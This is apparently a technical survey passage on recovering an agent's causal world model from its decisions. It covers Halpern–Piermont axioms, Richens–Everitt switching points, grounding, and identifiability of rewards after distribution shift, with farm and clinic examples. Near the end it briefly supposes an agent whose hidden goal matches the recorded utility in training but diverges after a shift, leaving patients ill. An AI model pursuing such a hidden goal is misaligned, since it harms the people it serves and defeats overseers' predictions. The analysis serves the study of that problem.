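Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem concerns whether an agent can still plan efficiently under this kind of uncertainty. They prove that the best achievable value over any finite number of steps is a "piecewise linear and convex" function of the joint belief. For a single day in the field, for example, the graph of the best achievable utility against the probability of rain consists of two straight lines, one for each decision, and bends upwards where they meet at 7/13. Standard planning algorithms rely on this shape, and other kinds of uncertainty about the environment can destroy it. However, the theorem doesn't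 limit the number of pieces, and the paper reports no experiments. The update also keeps σ fixed, so it suits a gauge that jams once better than one that repeatedly jams and comes free.

### When an outcome contradicts the model

Updating can only move probability among the shifts the agent already considers possible. If every model it considers possible gives an observation zero probability, the update would require dividing by zero.

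*Unintended Consequences* handles this with a "conditional probability system", which gives the agent a probability distribution μ_F over causal models for every set F of models that the evidence might leave standing. The distributions have to fit together: if F″ lies within F′ and F′ lies within F, then

μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′)

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities, except that μ_F′ is defined even when the agent gave F′ a probability of zero. In that case μ_F′ is a fallback, which the paper treats as the analyst's description of how the agent will react. The agent need not be aware of it beforehand.

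In one of the paper's examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He believes that the bounty will make people hunt snakes and that hunting will wipe them out. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, the cobra population doubles, and his utility is −5. His model can't explain this, so he falls back on one that includes breeding, and withdraws the bounty.

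In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, so they never skip it, and every sunrise is consistent with their model. The paper calls this a steady state, meaning that the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces no evidence that would change those beliefs.

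An agent may never reach a steady state. Suppose it is choosing between two levers and is sure that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually pay out 50% of the time. Whichever lever it settles on will eventually look like the worse one, so it will switch, and it will keep switching forever. No single outcome contradicts its beliefs, because wins and losses are possible on both levers.

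The same thing limits how far this account helps with the field. An agent that is certain the gauge works gives a hundred wet readings in a row a probability of 1 in 2^100. Because that probability isn't zero, the agent never turns to its fallback and never irrigates. A person would surely have checked the gauge. *Unintended Consequences* does describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. This agent assigns each action a probability of revealing something unforeseen, and assigns a value to the discovery. It has most reason to explore when its familiar options are poor.

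When events contradict an agent's model, its response is hard for an observer to predict, because its earlier choices depended only on what it believed at the time. Two governors with the same model of cobras would introduce the same bounty, but when the snakes multiplied, one might withdraw it and the other might double it.

### Changes that interventions represent badly

M_σ has the same observed variables as M, so an intervention can't add one. If the farm installs a soil probe, the agent's old model contains no beliefs about how the probe's readings relate to rain. But Richens and Everitt do count removing an input to the policy as a local intervention. For example, a rain-first agent that loses its gauge will irrigate every day. They exclude shifts that change the decision itself, such as a new sprinkler that lets the agent water the field lightly.

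Selection effects are also difficult to write as interventions. Suppose a farmhand who can see the weather deals with the field himself when the gauge is right and calls the agent only when the gauge is wrong. On the days the agent works, a wet reading now means no rain, even though the weather and the gauge have not changed and the gauge is still right on 90% of all days. An intervention that makes the gauge always wrong would reproduce the agent's new experience, but it would wrongly imply that the gauge needs repair. Selection is usually represented by adding a variable for whether the agent is called and conditioning on it.

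Interventions don't represent changed goals well either. Suppose the farm's owner starts paying for water and wants the agent to use less of it. Utility is a variable in the model, so one could write this change as a new function for Y. The choice rule would then predict that the agent maximises the new Y. But an agent that learned to care about the crop may keep that goal, even if the owner clearly explains the cost of water.

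## Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

The two agents in the field act alike until somebody changes the gauge or the weather. To predict what they will do then, an observer must know which causal model each agent has. The observer can learn this from choices alone, either by asking each agent to rank possible interventions, including ones it will never carry out, or by putting it in many altered environments and watching how it adapts.

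### Preferences over interventions

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) takes the first approach. Its models are SCMs in which every variable has finitely many values. The inputs from outside the model, called external variables here, need not be hidden, because an agent may make its action depend on them.

The agent ranks *actions*. The simplest actions are atomic interventions on variables inside the model, such as do(S=wet), which sets the gauge to wet. Doing nothing also counts as an action. The agent can combine actions with "if", "then" and "else", as in "if it is raining, set the gauge to dry, else do nothing". The condition refers to the state before the intervention.

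Halpern and Piermont then ask when three things together explain a ranking:

- a causal model;
- a probability for each setting of the external variables;
- a utility for each complete description of all the variables.

Given values for the external variables, the causal model determines the initial values of the other variables. The action determines which intervention the agent makes in that situation, and the model, modified by that intervention, determines the outcome. The action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The model, probabilities and utilities represent the agent's ranking of actions if the agent prefers one action to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

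In such a ranking, a causal belief appears as indifference between two actions. Suppose an observer offers the agent a choice on a day when there is no rain, the gauge reads dry and nobody irrigates. The agent can set the gauge to wet, or do that and also make it rain. The gauge-first agent is indifferent because it thinks a wet gauge will bring rain anyway. The rain-first agent thinks changing the gauge does nothing for the crop, so it prefers the second action, since an unirrigated field is worth 1.0 with rain and only 0.1 without. In general, Halpern and Piermont say that an agent believes do(y) results in Z=z if it is indifferent between do(y) and do(y, z).

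### What the axioms require

Five axioms about the ranking are enough to guarantee a representation.

*Cancellation* makes the value of an action a sum of contributions from separate situations. Suppose one pair of actions is "always jam the gauge" and "do nothing", and another is "jam the gauge only if it is raining" and "jam the gauge only if it is not raining". Whatever the weather, one action in each pair jams the gauge and the other leaves it alone. So if the agent likes always jamming at least as much as jamming only in the rain, it must like jamming only in dry weather at least as much as doing nothing. The axiom extends this from pairs to lists of any length.

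*Model uniqueness* is the axiom that, for each setting of the external variables, the agent treats at most one complete description of the world as non-null. Halpern and Piermont call a description "null" if the agent doesn't care what it would do if the description were true, for example because it considers the description impossible. Under this axiom, the agent can be uncertain only about the external variables, not about the functions. An agent that is unsure whether the gauge works can still satisfy the axiom if the model has an external variable for whether the gauge works.

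*Definiteness* requires every intervention to have some result for every other variable, in the sense of indifference above.

*Centeredness* means that setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing. An agent violates it if it would pay someone to set a gauge to "wet" when the gauge already reads "wet".

*Recursivity* rules out loops in the agent's causal beliefs, even across different situations. For example, the agent cannot believe that the gauge affects the weather on some days and that the weather affects the gauge on others.

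Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking satisfies these five axioms if and only if it has a representation of the kind described above. In the proof, they order complete descriptions of the world by how close they are to one another, following the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, and then convert this ordering into the functions of a causal model. An observer can use the axioms to test whether any causal model fits a given agent. Halpern and Piermont call an agent that passes this test "causally sophisticated".

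### How much a ranking determines

Several models may fit the same ranking. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique exactly when a stronger form of definiteness holds, in which each intervention has only one value that counts as its result. This uniqueness covers only settings of the external variables that are not null, because an agent's ranking carries no information about what the agent thinks would happen in circumstances it has ruled out.

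The agents in the field fail the stronger condition because neither cares about the gauge reading for its own sake. The rain-first agent is indifferent between making it rain, making it rain with the gauge set to wet, and making it rain with the gauge set to dry. Its ranking shows that it doesn't think the gauge causes rain, but not that it thinks rain affects the gauge. A small bonus for every wet reading would reveal the second belief. Letting the agent make it rain and then read the gauge before deciding whether to irrigate might also reveal it, but Halpern and Piermont leave sequences of actions to future work.

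Their theorem also does not uniquely determine the agent's probabilities and utilities. Suppose there is no gauge, and an agent thinks that half of all days are naturally rainy. As before, its utilities are 0.4 with rain and 0.8 without if it irrigates, and 1.0 and 0.1 if it doesn't. Another agent thinks that 80% of days are naturally rainy but cares only a quarter as much about what happens on them, so its utilities on those days are 0.1 if it irrigates and 0.25 if it doesn't. Each of its expected utilities is 0.4 times the first agent's, so the two agents rank all actions in the same order. If both then learn that 80% of days will be naturally rainy from now on, the first agent stops irrigating (its expected utility is 0.48 if it irrigates and 0.82 if it doesn't), while the second continues (0.24 and 0.22). An observer can remove this ambiguity by assuming that an agent's utility does not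 depend on the external variables, but cannot confirm that assumption from the ranking.

The amount of information required is also enormous. Rain, gauge and irrigation have two values each, so there are 27 atomic interventions, including the one that does nothing. With two yes-or-no external variables, there are 32 complete descriptions of the world, and an action can assign any of the 27 interventions to each of them. There are therefore more than 10^45 actions to rank, and many of them require control over whether it rains.

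Others have proposed different accounts of subjective causal belief. As Halpern and Piermont describe them, Schenone and, separately, Ellis and Thysen define causation statistically, as a lack of conditional independence between variables. Alexander and Gilboa instead connect causation to a reduction in Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. Halpern and Piermont argue that recovering the functions of a causal model gives more detail about the mechanisms an agent has in mind. An observer needs that detail to replace one mechanism and recalculate.

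### Watching an agent adapt

We can't ask a bear to rank interventions on the climate. The approach of Richens and Everitt avoids this problem by using only the agent's actual decisions, but it needs them in a great many environments. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables the environment contains, including all common causes. The agent is told about each shift in the environment, and the observer sees which policy it then follows. The shifts are the local interventions described in the last section, mixtures of them, and changes that hide some of the agent's observations.

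Richens and Everitt make two assumptions about the decision. First, it doesn't affect any environment variable that affects the utility. Irrigating the field meets this condition because it changes neither the rain nor the gauge, and labelling a picture meets it too. Prescribing a drug that prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure does not meet it if blood pressure is one of the variables. Second, the best policy must depend on how likely the states of the environment are. If one decision were best in every state, the agent could adapt perfectly without knowing anything about its environment.

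The method relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to the other. Suppose an agent chooses between d=1 and d=0, and gets utility 1 if its decision matches a hidden variable X and 0 otherwise. Choosing d=1 over d=0 therefore gains 1 if X=1 and loses 1 if X=0. In the normal environment the agent chooses d=1, which shows only that it thinks X=1 is more likely than not.

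The observer now tells the agent that it will face the normal environment with probability q, and otherwise an environment in which someone has set X to 0. When q is 0, the agent chooses d=0. As q rises, it switches to d=1 at q = 0.625. At that point the two decisions must be equally good. Writing g for the expected gain from choosing d=1 in the normal environment,

0.625 × g − 0.375 × 1 = 0

and so g = 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. Since g is P(X=1) − P(X=0), the agent's decisions imply that P(X=1) = 0.8. The observer never sees X, and the agent never states a probability.

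Richens and Everitt estimate the switching point by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent makes each decision. If the agent is perfectly consistent, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range is faster and locates the switching point to within a tenth of a percentage point in ten trials.

The observer needs to know the agent's utility to do this calculation. An observer who wrongly believed that the agent loses only 0.5 when X=0 would infer from the same switching point that P(X=1) is about 0.53. If the observer thought the loss was 2, the result would be 1.07, and the observer could at least tell there was a mistake, because a probability can't exceed 1.

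### From switching points to causal structure

To find out which variables affect which, the observer repeats this procedure while holding variables fixed. In the field, the observer can ask what each agent thinks a wet reading depends on. Suppose the agent knows that on a share q of days someone makes it rain and leaves the gauge alone, and on the other days someone keeps the rain off and jams the gauge on "wet". The observer then watches what the agent does when the gauge reads wet.

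On the first kind of day, irrigating costs 0.6, and the gauge reads wet with some probability P that the observer wants to know. On the second kind, irrigating gains 0.7, and the gauge always reads wet. The agent is indifferent when

q × P × 0.6 = (1 − q) × 0.7

The rain-first agent stops irrigating on wet readings once q exceeds 56%, which gives P = 0.9. The gauge-first agent stops at 70%, which gives P = 0.5. The table shows the results of this test and three similar ones. In each test, someone makes the change in the first column on a share q of days. On the remaining days, they fix both the weather and the gauge to favour the opposite decision.

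| Change | What the observer infers | Rain-first agent | Gauge-first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it rain | Chance of a wet reading | 0.9 (switches at 56%) | 0.5 (switches at 70%) |
| Keep the rain off | Chance of a wet reading | 0.1 (switches at 90%) | 0.5 (switches at 63%) |
| Jam the gauge on "wet" | Chance of rain | 0.5 (switches at 92%) | 0.9 (switches at 60%) |
| Jam the gauge on "dry" | Chance of rain | 0.5 (switches at 92%) | 0.1 (switches at 51%) |

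In the rain-first agent's model, changing the weather changes the chance of a wet reading, but jamming the gauge does not change the chance of rain. In the gauge-first agent's model, the reverse is true. The observer now has both complete models, even though the agents made identical decisions in the unaltered field.

Richens and Everitt's first theorem extends this to any number of variables. For almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, the best policies under all of these shifts determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. These include variables the agent never observes and variables, like the gauge, that matter only because the agent uses them to decide. The proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones.

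In one of their examples, doctors can cure two diseases but can't observe them. The records show only whether the doctor prescribes a painkiller, which helps more with one disease than the other. Suppose patients arrive who have been cured of one disease, and the doctor adjusts their prescriptions, perhaps by trial and error. By watching these adjustments, an observer can work out how common each disease is and whether one causes the other.

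Here "almost all" means that an environment drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception to the theorem. The conditional probabilities and rescaled utilities of an environment of this kind form a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The exceptions are lists that satisfy certain polynomial equations, and they take up no volume in the space of all lists, just as a line takes up no area in a square. One exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of another variable but not its average, and only the average matters for expected utility. No decision would depend on the first variable, so no decision could reveal it. However, environments that people design are not random draws, and exact ties and symmetries may be more common in them.

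### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent finds the best policy every time. An agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by following its policy instead of the best one. Richens and Everitt's second theorem shows that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, the observer can still recover an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

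In the example with the hidden variable X, an agent with regret of up to 0.05 could switch at any q between 0.594 and 0.656. An observer who assumed the switching point was optimal would estimate P(X=1) to be between 0.76 and 0.84. With regret of up to 0.1, the estimate would be between 0.73 and 0.89.

Errors of this size can hide weak causal links. If the observer adds a link only when such errors could not explain the evidence for it, the recovered graph may lack some links but will contain no false ones.

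Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. For each environment, they randomly chose which variable caused the other, the probabilities, and the utilities. Their simulated agent picked at random between its two decisions whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. When the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

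These are very small environments, and the method had the correct variables and utilities. With more variables, the observer needs many more interventions, and errors in early estimates carry over into later ones. If each trial shows a single action instead of the agent's exact policy, the number of trials an observer needs is an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety*.

The third theorem proves the converse, that anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best policy for every soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the calculated policy's regret is at most proportional to the error. Together, the theorems mean that adapting well to all these shifts requires the same information as knowing the causal model. An agent that can adapt this well while pursuing one goal therefore has enough information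 to pursue any other goal in the same environment.

It also follows that an agent can't learn to adapt this well from data that don't determine the causal model. Records of ordinary days in the field look the same whether rain moves the gauge or the gauge causes rain. Without further assumptions, no learning method could use these records alone to train an agent to handle both jammed gauges and changes in the weather. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem.

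### Changing the goal instead of the environment

Most decisions affect the environment in ways that matter later. Richens and Everitt excluded such decisions mainly to simplify their proofs, so they expected their first two theorems to hold for these decisions too. *General agents contain world models* covers agents whose actions change the state of the environment, but its method varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. The method uses a goal and a policy to find the model, whereas planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find the goal.

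The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then performing some action in another, or a set of such sequences, any one of which the agent can complete to succeed. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

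Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's gripper picks up a part. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways over its next 100 attempts: pick up the part at most k times, or pick it up more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of the two. If the gripper works 80% of the time, a robot that chooses optimally commits to "more than k" for every k up to 79 and to "at most k" from 80 onwards. The observer can therefore estimate the gripper's success rate from the value of k at which the robot's choice switches.

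The paper's main theorem bounds the error of a model that an observer extracts with such goals. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1. If P is 0.5, the agent is perfect and its goals have up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07. An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate gives the same guarantee if its goals have up to 1,001 steps. So even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must have a policy that encodes an accurate model, as long as it fails no more often than the bound allows. Rare transitions are harder to recover, because an error that is small in absolute terms can still be many times larger than P itself.

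The paper's experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, and those with more data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does. This suggests that an observer may only need the agent to do well on average, although nobody has proved this and the environment was tiny.

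A second theorem shows that the method can't work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even an observer who sees the best policy for every one-step goal can't narrow down the transition probabilities at all, because each policy shows only which action is most likely to bring about an outcome, not how likely the outcome is. The decisions in the field also took a single step, but there the observer knew the utilities and mixed environments in known proportions, and could measure probabilities against them.

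The extracted model also lacks some of the causal information an observer needs to predict how the agent will adapt. It contains the probability of each combination of tomorrow's weather and gauge reading, given today's state and action. These probabilities are almost always compatible with either variable causing the other. An agent could therefore achieve every goal it received without knowing whether rain moves the gauge. An observer who had extracted that agent's model could not predict what the agent would do if the gauge jammed. The paper concludes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

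### Whose model the observer recovers

Halpern and Piermont's axioms don't refer to the real world, so a representation that satisfies them describes the agent's subjective model, M̂. Richens and Everitt measure regret by what happens in the real environment, so their theorems recover the environment model, M. The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* also recovers a model of the environment, for the same reason.

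But the calculation from switching points uses only the agent's decisions and its utility. Applied to the gauge-first agent, it gives a complete and consistent model in which the gauge causes rain. An observer who assumed that this agent had low regret would wrongly conclude that the model is true of the environment.

*General agents contain world models* makes the second use explicit. If we assume only that an agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound. This assumption allows the agent to make planning mistakes, but unlike the assumption that it performs well in the real world, it presupposes that the agent has a model.

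The observer needs M̂ to predict the agent's policy. If the agent performs well under a wide range of shifts, M̂ and M must agree closely about everything that affects its utility, and the observer can study the environment instead of the agent. If the agent performs badly, the observer has to rely on the agent's consistency. An observer who has seen the agent in only a few environments may not be able to tell which case applies.

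### Whether one can fit a model to anything

*General agents contain world models* raises an objection to theorems like Halpern and Piermont's. One may be able to assign a model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, but the agent clearly didn't need to learn a model to act that way. If its utility is the same whatever happens, every policy is optimal, including a random one. An agent indifferent between all actions also satisfies all five of Halpern and Piermont's axioms. Every description of the world is null for this agent, so any causal model fits it equally well.

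The same problem affects agents that don't act at random. *Math for AI safety* points out that an observer can't recover both a goal and a model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model produce the same behaviour. For example, the two agents described earlier ranked every action alike but disagreed about how often it rains.

Fixing the utility in advance removes the easy fits. With the field's usual utilities, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to irrigate has a regret of 0.3 if it always rains and 0.35 if it never does. An observer who knew only that the agent's regret never exceeds 0.35 could not infer anything about the environment, because tossing a coin stays within that bound in any weather.

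The controller that shuts its valve on every wet reading fails in a different way. In the first test in the table of switching points, it never switches. When q is 0, an agent that understood the intervention would know there was no rain and would irrigate, whatever it believed about gauges. No causal model with these utilities can explain why the controller doesn't. An observer could still suppose that the controller has a causal model but is never informed of interventions, though this would add nothing to the prediction that it will keep shutting its valve on every wet reading.

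Richens and Everitt contrast their result with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. That theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and the function could be trivial, though people often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt make a stronger claim, because their agent's decisions have to change in the right way each time somebody changes the system.

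Still, their theorems concern the information in an agent's policy, so a list of the right decisions for every shift would also determine a causal model.

An observer can check whether a fitted model is more than a summary of past choices. A model of two yes-or-no variables needs only three probabilities, and the table of switching points has four rows, which leaves one row to test the model. An agent who thinks the weather moves the gauge, for example, must give rain the same chance whether the gauge jams on "wet" or on "dry". An agent whose answers changed with every intervention would not fit any model without a loop or a hidden common cause. The observer can also use the recovered models to predict decisions in new mixtures of conditions. If both agents learn that the gauge jams on "wet" on some days and works on the others, the rain-first agent should start irrigating on wet readings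 once jams are common enough, and the gauge-first agent should never do so.

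## Why behaviour in training does not settle the choice after a shift

The observer in the last section had to change the weather and jam the gauge to find out what an agent in the field thinks a wet reading depends on. Often nobody can run such tests before the agent starts work in new conditions, and the observer has only records from the agent's training environment. These records may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in the new conditions, even if there are infinitely many of them and the agent has learned everything they contain.

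### Grounding

The records describe M, but the observer needs M̂ to make a prediction. Bellot and colleagues connect the two with an assumption they call *grounding*. An agent is grounded in M if, for every decision d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here P_d(V) is the joint distribution of all observed variables in M when an intervention sets the decision to d, and P̂_d(V) is the corresponding distribution in M̂. A grounded agent therefore knows how likely every combination of outcomes is after each decision it could make. It can still be wrong about what would happen if something other than its decision changed.

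The rain-first and gauge-first agents are both grounded, because their models give the same, correct joint distribution for each decision.

Bellot and colleagues think grounding may be reasonable for an agent that learned by reinforcement learning in M, trying out decisions and receiving rewards for their results. Grounding is less plausible for an agent that only studied what others did. Given the records of the clinic described earlier, such an agent could wrongly conclude that only treatment 1 works.

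Even reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee grounding, because an agent with wrong probabilities, like the one that thought the gauge was right only 60% of the time, can still earn the highest possible reward.

### Why the records must include every decision

If an agent is grounded and the observer knows P_d(V) for every d, the observer can work out the agent's policy in training by calculating the expected utility of each decision. But the records come from an agent following some policy π, not from an experiment that forces each decision in turn. Bellot and colleagues prove a lemma that converts one into the other:

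P_d(w, c) = P_π(w | d, c) × P_π(c)

where c is the context and w stands for the values of all the other variables apart from the decision, including the utility.

The second factor is correct because the decision can't change the context. The first is correct because conditioning and intervening give the same result when the decision depends only on the context and independent chance. The clinic's physicians don't meet this condition because they based their decisions on the patient's age, which the records don't show.

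Suppose a system gives treatment 0 to a random 10% of patients, and 4% of all patients get treatment 0 and recover. The recovery rate on treatment 0 is 0.04 / 0.1 = 40%. If the system never gave treatment 0, the calculation would be 0 / 0, and the records would contain no information about that treatment. So the observer needs *positivity*, meaning that every decision has a nonzero probability in every context that comes up.

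Bellot and colleagues require every combination of values of all the variables to have a positive probability, which is a stronger condition than the lemma needs. Their medical example violates this condition, because no patients with one of the blood pressure levels stay ill on treatment 1.

Positivity conflicts with the choice rule because an agent that always picks the best decision never tries the others, unless they are tied for best. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the records could come from a period when the agent was still exploring. Records of someone else's random choices would also work, because P_d(V) describes the environment, not the agent.

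*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a related problem when several agents act at once. A system that learns from recordings of traffic may treat the next car's movement as the reason to accelerate, when the real reason is the green light. Ghosh replaced a share of the experts' actions with random ones in three simulated coordination tasks, and reports that errors in the recovered causal structure shrank as that share grew.

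### Two models that fit the same records

Bellot and colleagues show with their medical example that the observer may be unable to predict the agent's choice after a shift even if the agent is grounded, positivity holds and the records are unlimited.

The agent chooses treatment 0 or treatment 1 (D) for each patient and wants the patient to recover (Y = 1). Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The types stand for everything other than the treatment that affects a patient's health, such as fitness. The records show whether the patient's blood pressure is at a certain level (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0). Types 1 and 4 have Z = 1, and the others have Z = 0.

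Models A and B agree on all of this but have different functions for recovery. The table lists the types that recover in each case.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0, Z = 0 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Treatment 0, Z = 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Treatment 1, Z = 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Treatment 1, Z = 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 |

In training, each type has only its usual blood pressure. For example, type 3 has Z = 0, so it recovers on treatment 0 and stays ill on treatment 1 in both models. Working through all five types gives the same results for model A and model B:

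| Type | Z | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 2 | 0 | Stays ill | Recovers |
| 3 | 0 | Recovers | Stays ill |
| 4 | 1 | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | 0 | Stays ill | Stays ill |

So 40% of patients recover on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, and a grounded agent prescribes treatment 1 whichever model it has. The models fit the records equally well, and even an observer who knew every patient's type and what each treatment would do for that patient could not tell the models apart.

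The hospital then wants to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them. Under this intervention, only the rows with Z = 1 in the first table matter. In model A, the success rate is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0, so an agent with this model keeps prescribing treatment 1. In model B, the success rate is 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 0, so an agent with this model switches to treatment 0.

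### The hidden common cause

The two models agree about types 1 and 4, because these patients have Z = 1 anyway and the second drug changes nothing for them. The other three types never have Z = 1 in training, so a model can assign them any response to Z = 1 and still fit the records.

The records are misleading because the patient's type is a hidden common cause of blood pressure and recovery. Among recorded patients with Z = 1, everyone recovers on treatment 1 and only half recover on treatment 0. If blood pressure were unrelated to type, these patients would be representative, and the success rates with the second drug would be 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. An observer who could rule out a hidden common cause could predict that the agent will prescribe treatment 1.

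Knowing the order of events is not enough to tell models A and B apart, although it would have been enough for the two agents in the field. In both models, blood pressure affects recovery, and neither recovery nor the treatment affects blood pressure.

Developers who have only the training data cannot tell any better than an outside observer whether the agent learned model A or model B. The agent learned from that same data, which fit both models equally well, so which one it learned must depend on something else, such as the kinds of model its learning method favours.

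### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, shows that the problem behind this example is almost universal and not a product of the numbers chosen. Causal questions fall into three layers: observational, interventional and counterfactual. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) puts it, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM that matches the given SCM on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. According to the theorem, the SCMs for which any layer collapses to a lower one have measure zero, like the exceptions to Richens and Everitt's first theorem.

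*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes a stronger claim about the first two layers, that without further assumptions the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones. One layer up, the interventional distributions do determine all the counterfactual ones for some SCMs.

The theorem applies to each treatment separately, even though P_d(V) already comes from an intervention on the treatment. Holding the treatment fixed leaves a smaller SCM that contains only blood pressure and recovery. P_d(V) is the observational distribution of this smaller model, and the effect of the second drug is an interventional quantity in it. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the saying "no causes-in, no causes-out" for this limit, which neither more records nor more computing power would remove.

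The theorem guarantees only that some questions stay open, and the agent's choice after a particular shift may not be one of them. Suppose that 95% of patients had Z = 1 even without the second drug, and that treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured none. With the second drug, treatment 1 would cure at least 95% of all patients and treatment 0 at most 5%, however the remaining patients responded, so every grounded agent would prescribe treatment 1.

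### When the goal is the unknown

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows how the environment works and looks for a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour. In the medical example, the observer instead knows what the agent wants and looks for the agent's causal model.

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe exactly how much ambiguity remains after infinitely many observations, as does *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The same test applies to causal models. Models A and B both recommend treatment 1 in training, so the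 ambiguity between them is harmless there. It matters only once patients take the second drug.

One of their theorems covers an observer who learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. The reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. In training, the next state follows a distribution τ₁(s, a), and after the shift it follows τ₂(s, a). Many kinds of data, including the full set of optimal policies, depend only on the average reward of each action under τ₁. For any true reward function R₁ and any numbers L(s, a), Skalse and colleagues prove that there is another reward function R₂ which has the same averages as R₁ under τ₁, but which satisfies

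E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a), with S′ drawn from τ₂(s, a)

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. The data therefore place no limit on the average reward of those actions after the shift.

Suppose a farmer sends vegetables to market, and half the loads arrive fresh. If a fresh load is worth 1 and a spoiled one 0, the average reward is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if a fresh load were worth 0 and a spoiled one 1. Once the farmer buys a refrigerated truck and 90% of loads arrive fresh, the average is 0.9 with the first pair of rewards and 0.1 with the second. Rewards of 6.125 for a fresh load and −5.125 for a spoiled one would also average 0.5 before the purchase, but 5 after it.

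That last pair is possible only because the theorem allows rewards to be any real numbers. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the new average could still be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The result also holds only if the reward depends on the next state. If the farmer received a fixed reward for sending a load, whatever its condition on arrival, this ambiguity would disappear.

Imperfect agents can be more informative than perfect ones. If an agent makes more mistakes when two actions are close in value, an observer can use the frequency of its mistakes to estimate how close they are. Skalse and colleagues show that, under standard models of such mistakes, this narrows down the reward function, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the truck example. They expect data from several environments to help more, and Richens and Everitt relied on the same kind of variety to recover causal models.

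An observer may know neither the agent's goal nor its causal model. Bellot and colleagues conclude that, in this case, nothing can be inferred about the agent's choice after a shift without some assumption linking its real goal to the recorded utility. In the medical example, the agent might want some unrecorded outcome that treatment 0 produces in types 1 and 4 and treatment 1 produces in the other three types. It would then prescribe treatment 1 in training, like an agent that wants patients to recover. But if it also believed that, with the second drug, treatment 0 would produce this outcome in every patient and treatment 1 in none, it would switch to treatment 0 regardless of how many patients that left ill.

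## Bounds on the agent's choice after a shift

Models A and B fit the medical records equally well but imply opposite treatment choices once patients take the second drug. An observer who can't tell which model the agent has may still be able to predict something, because all the models that fit the records share some implications, as they did when 95% of patients already had the blood pressure level that the second drug produces (Z = 1). Bellot and colleagues generalize this reasoning by calculating how much the fitting models can differ about two decisions and predicting only what all of the models imply.

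### The preference gap

Suppose the observer wants to know whether an agent in context c will prefer decision d to decision d* after a shift σ. The *preference gap* between the two decisions is

Δ(d, d*) = E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

The gap is positive if the agent expects more utility from d, and negative if the agent expects more from d*. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the gap lies between −1 and 1.

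The observer doesn't know M̂, so it can't calculate the gap, but it can look for the smallest gap across all models that fit the records and the assumptions, such as grounding. If this minimum is above zero, the agent prefers d whichever of these models it has, so it will not choose d*.

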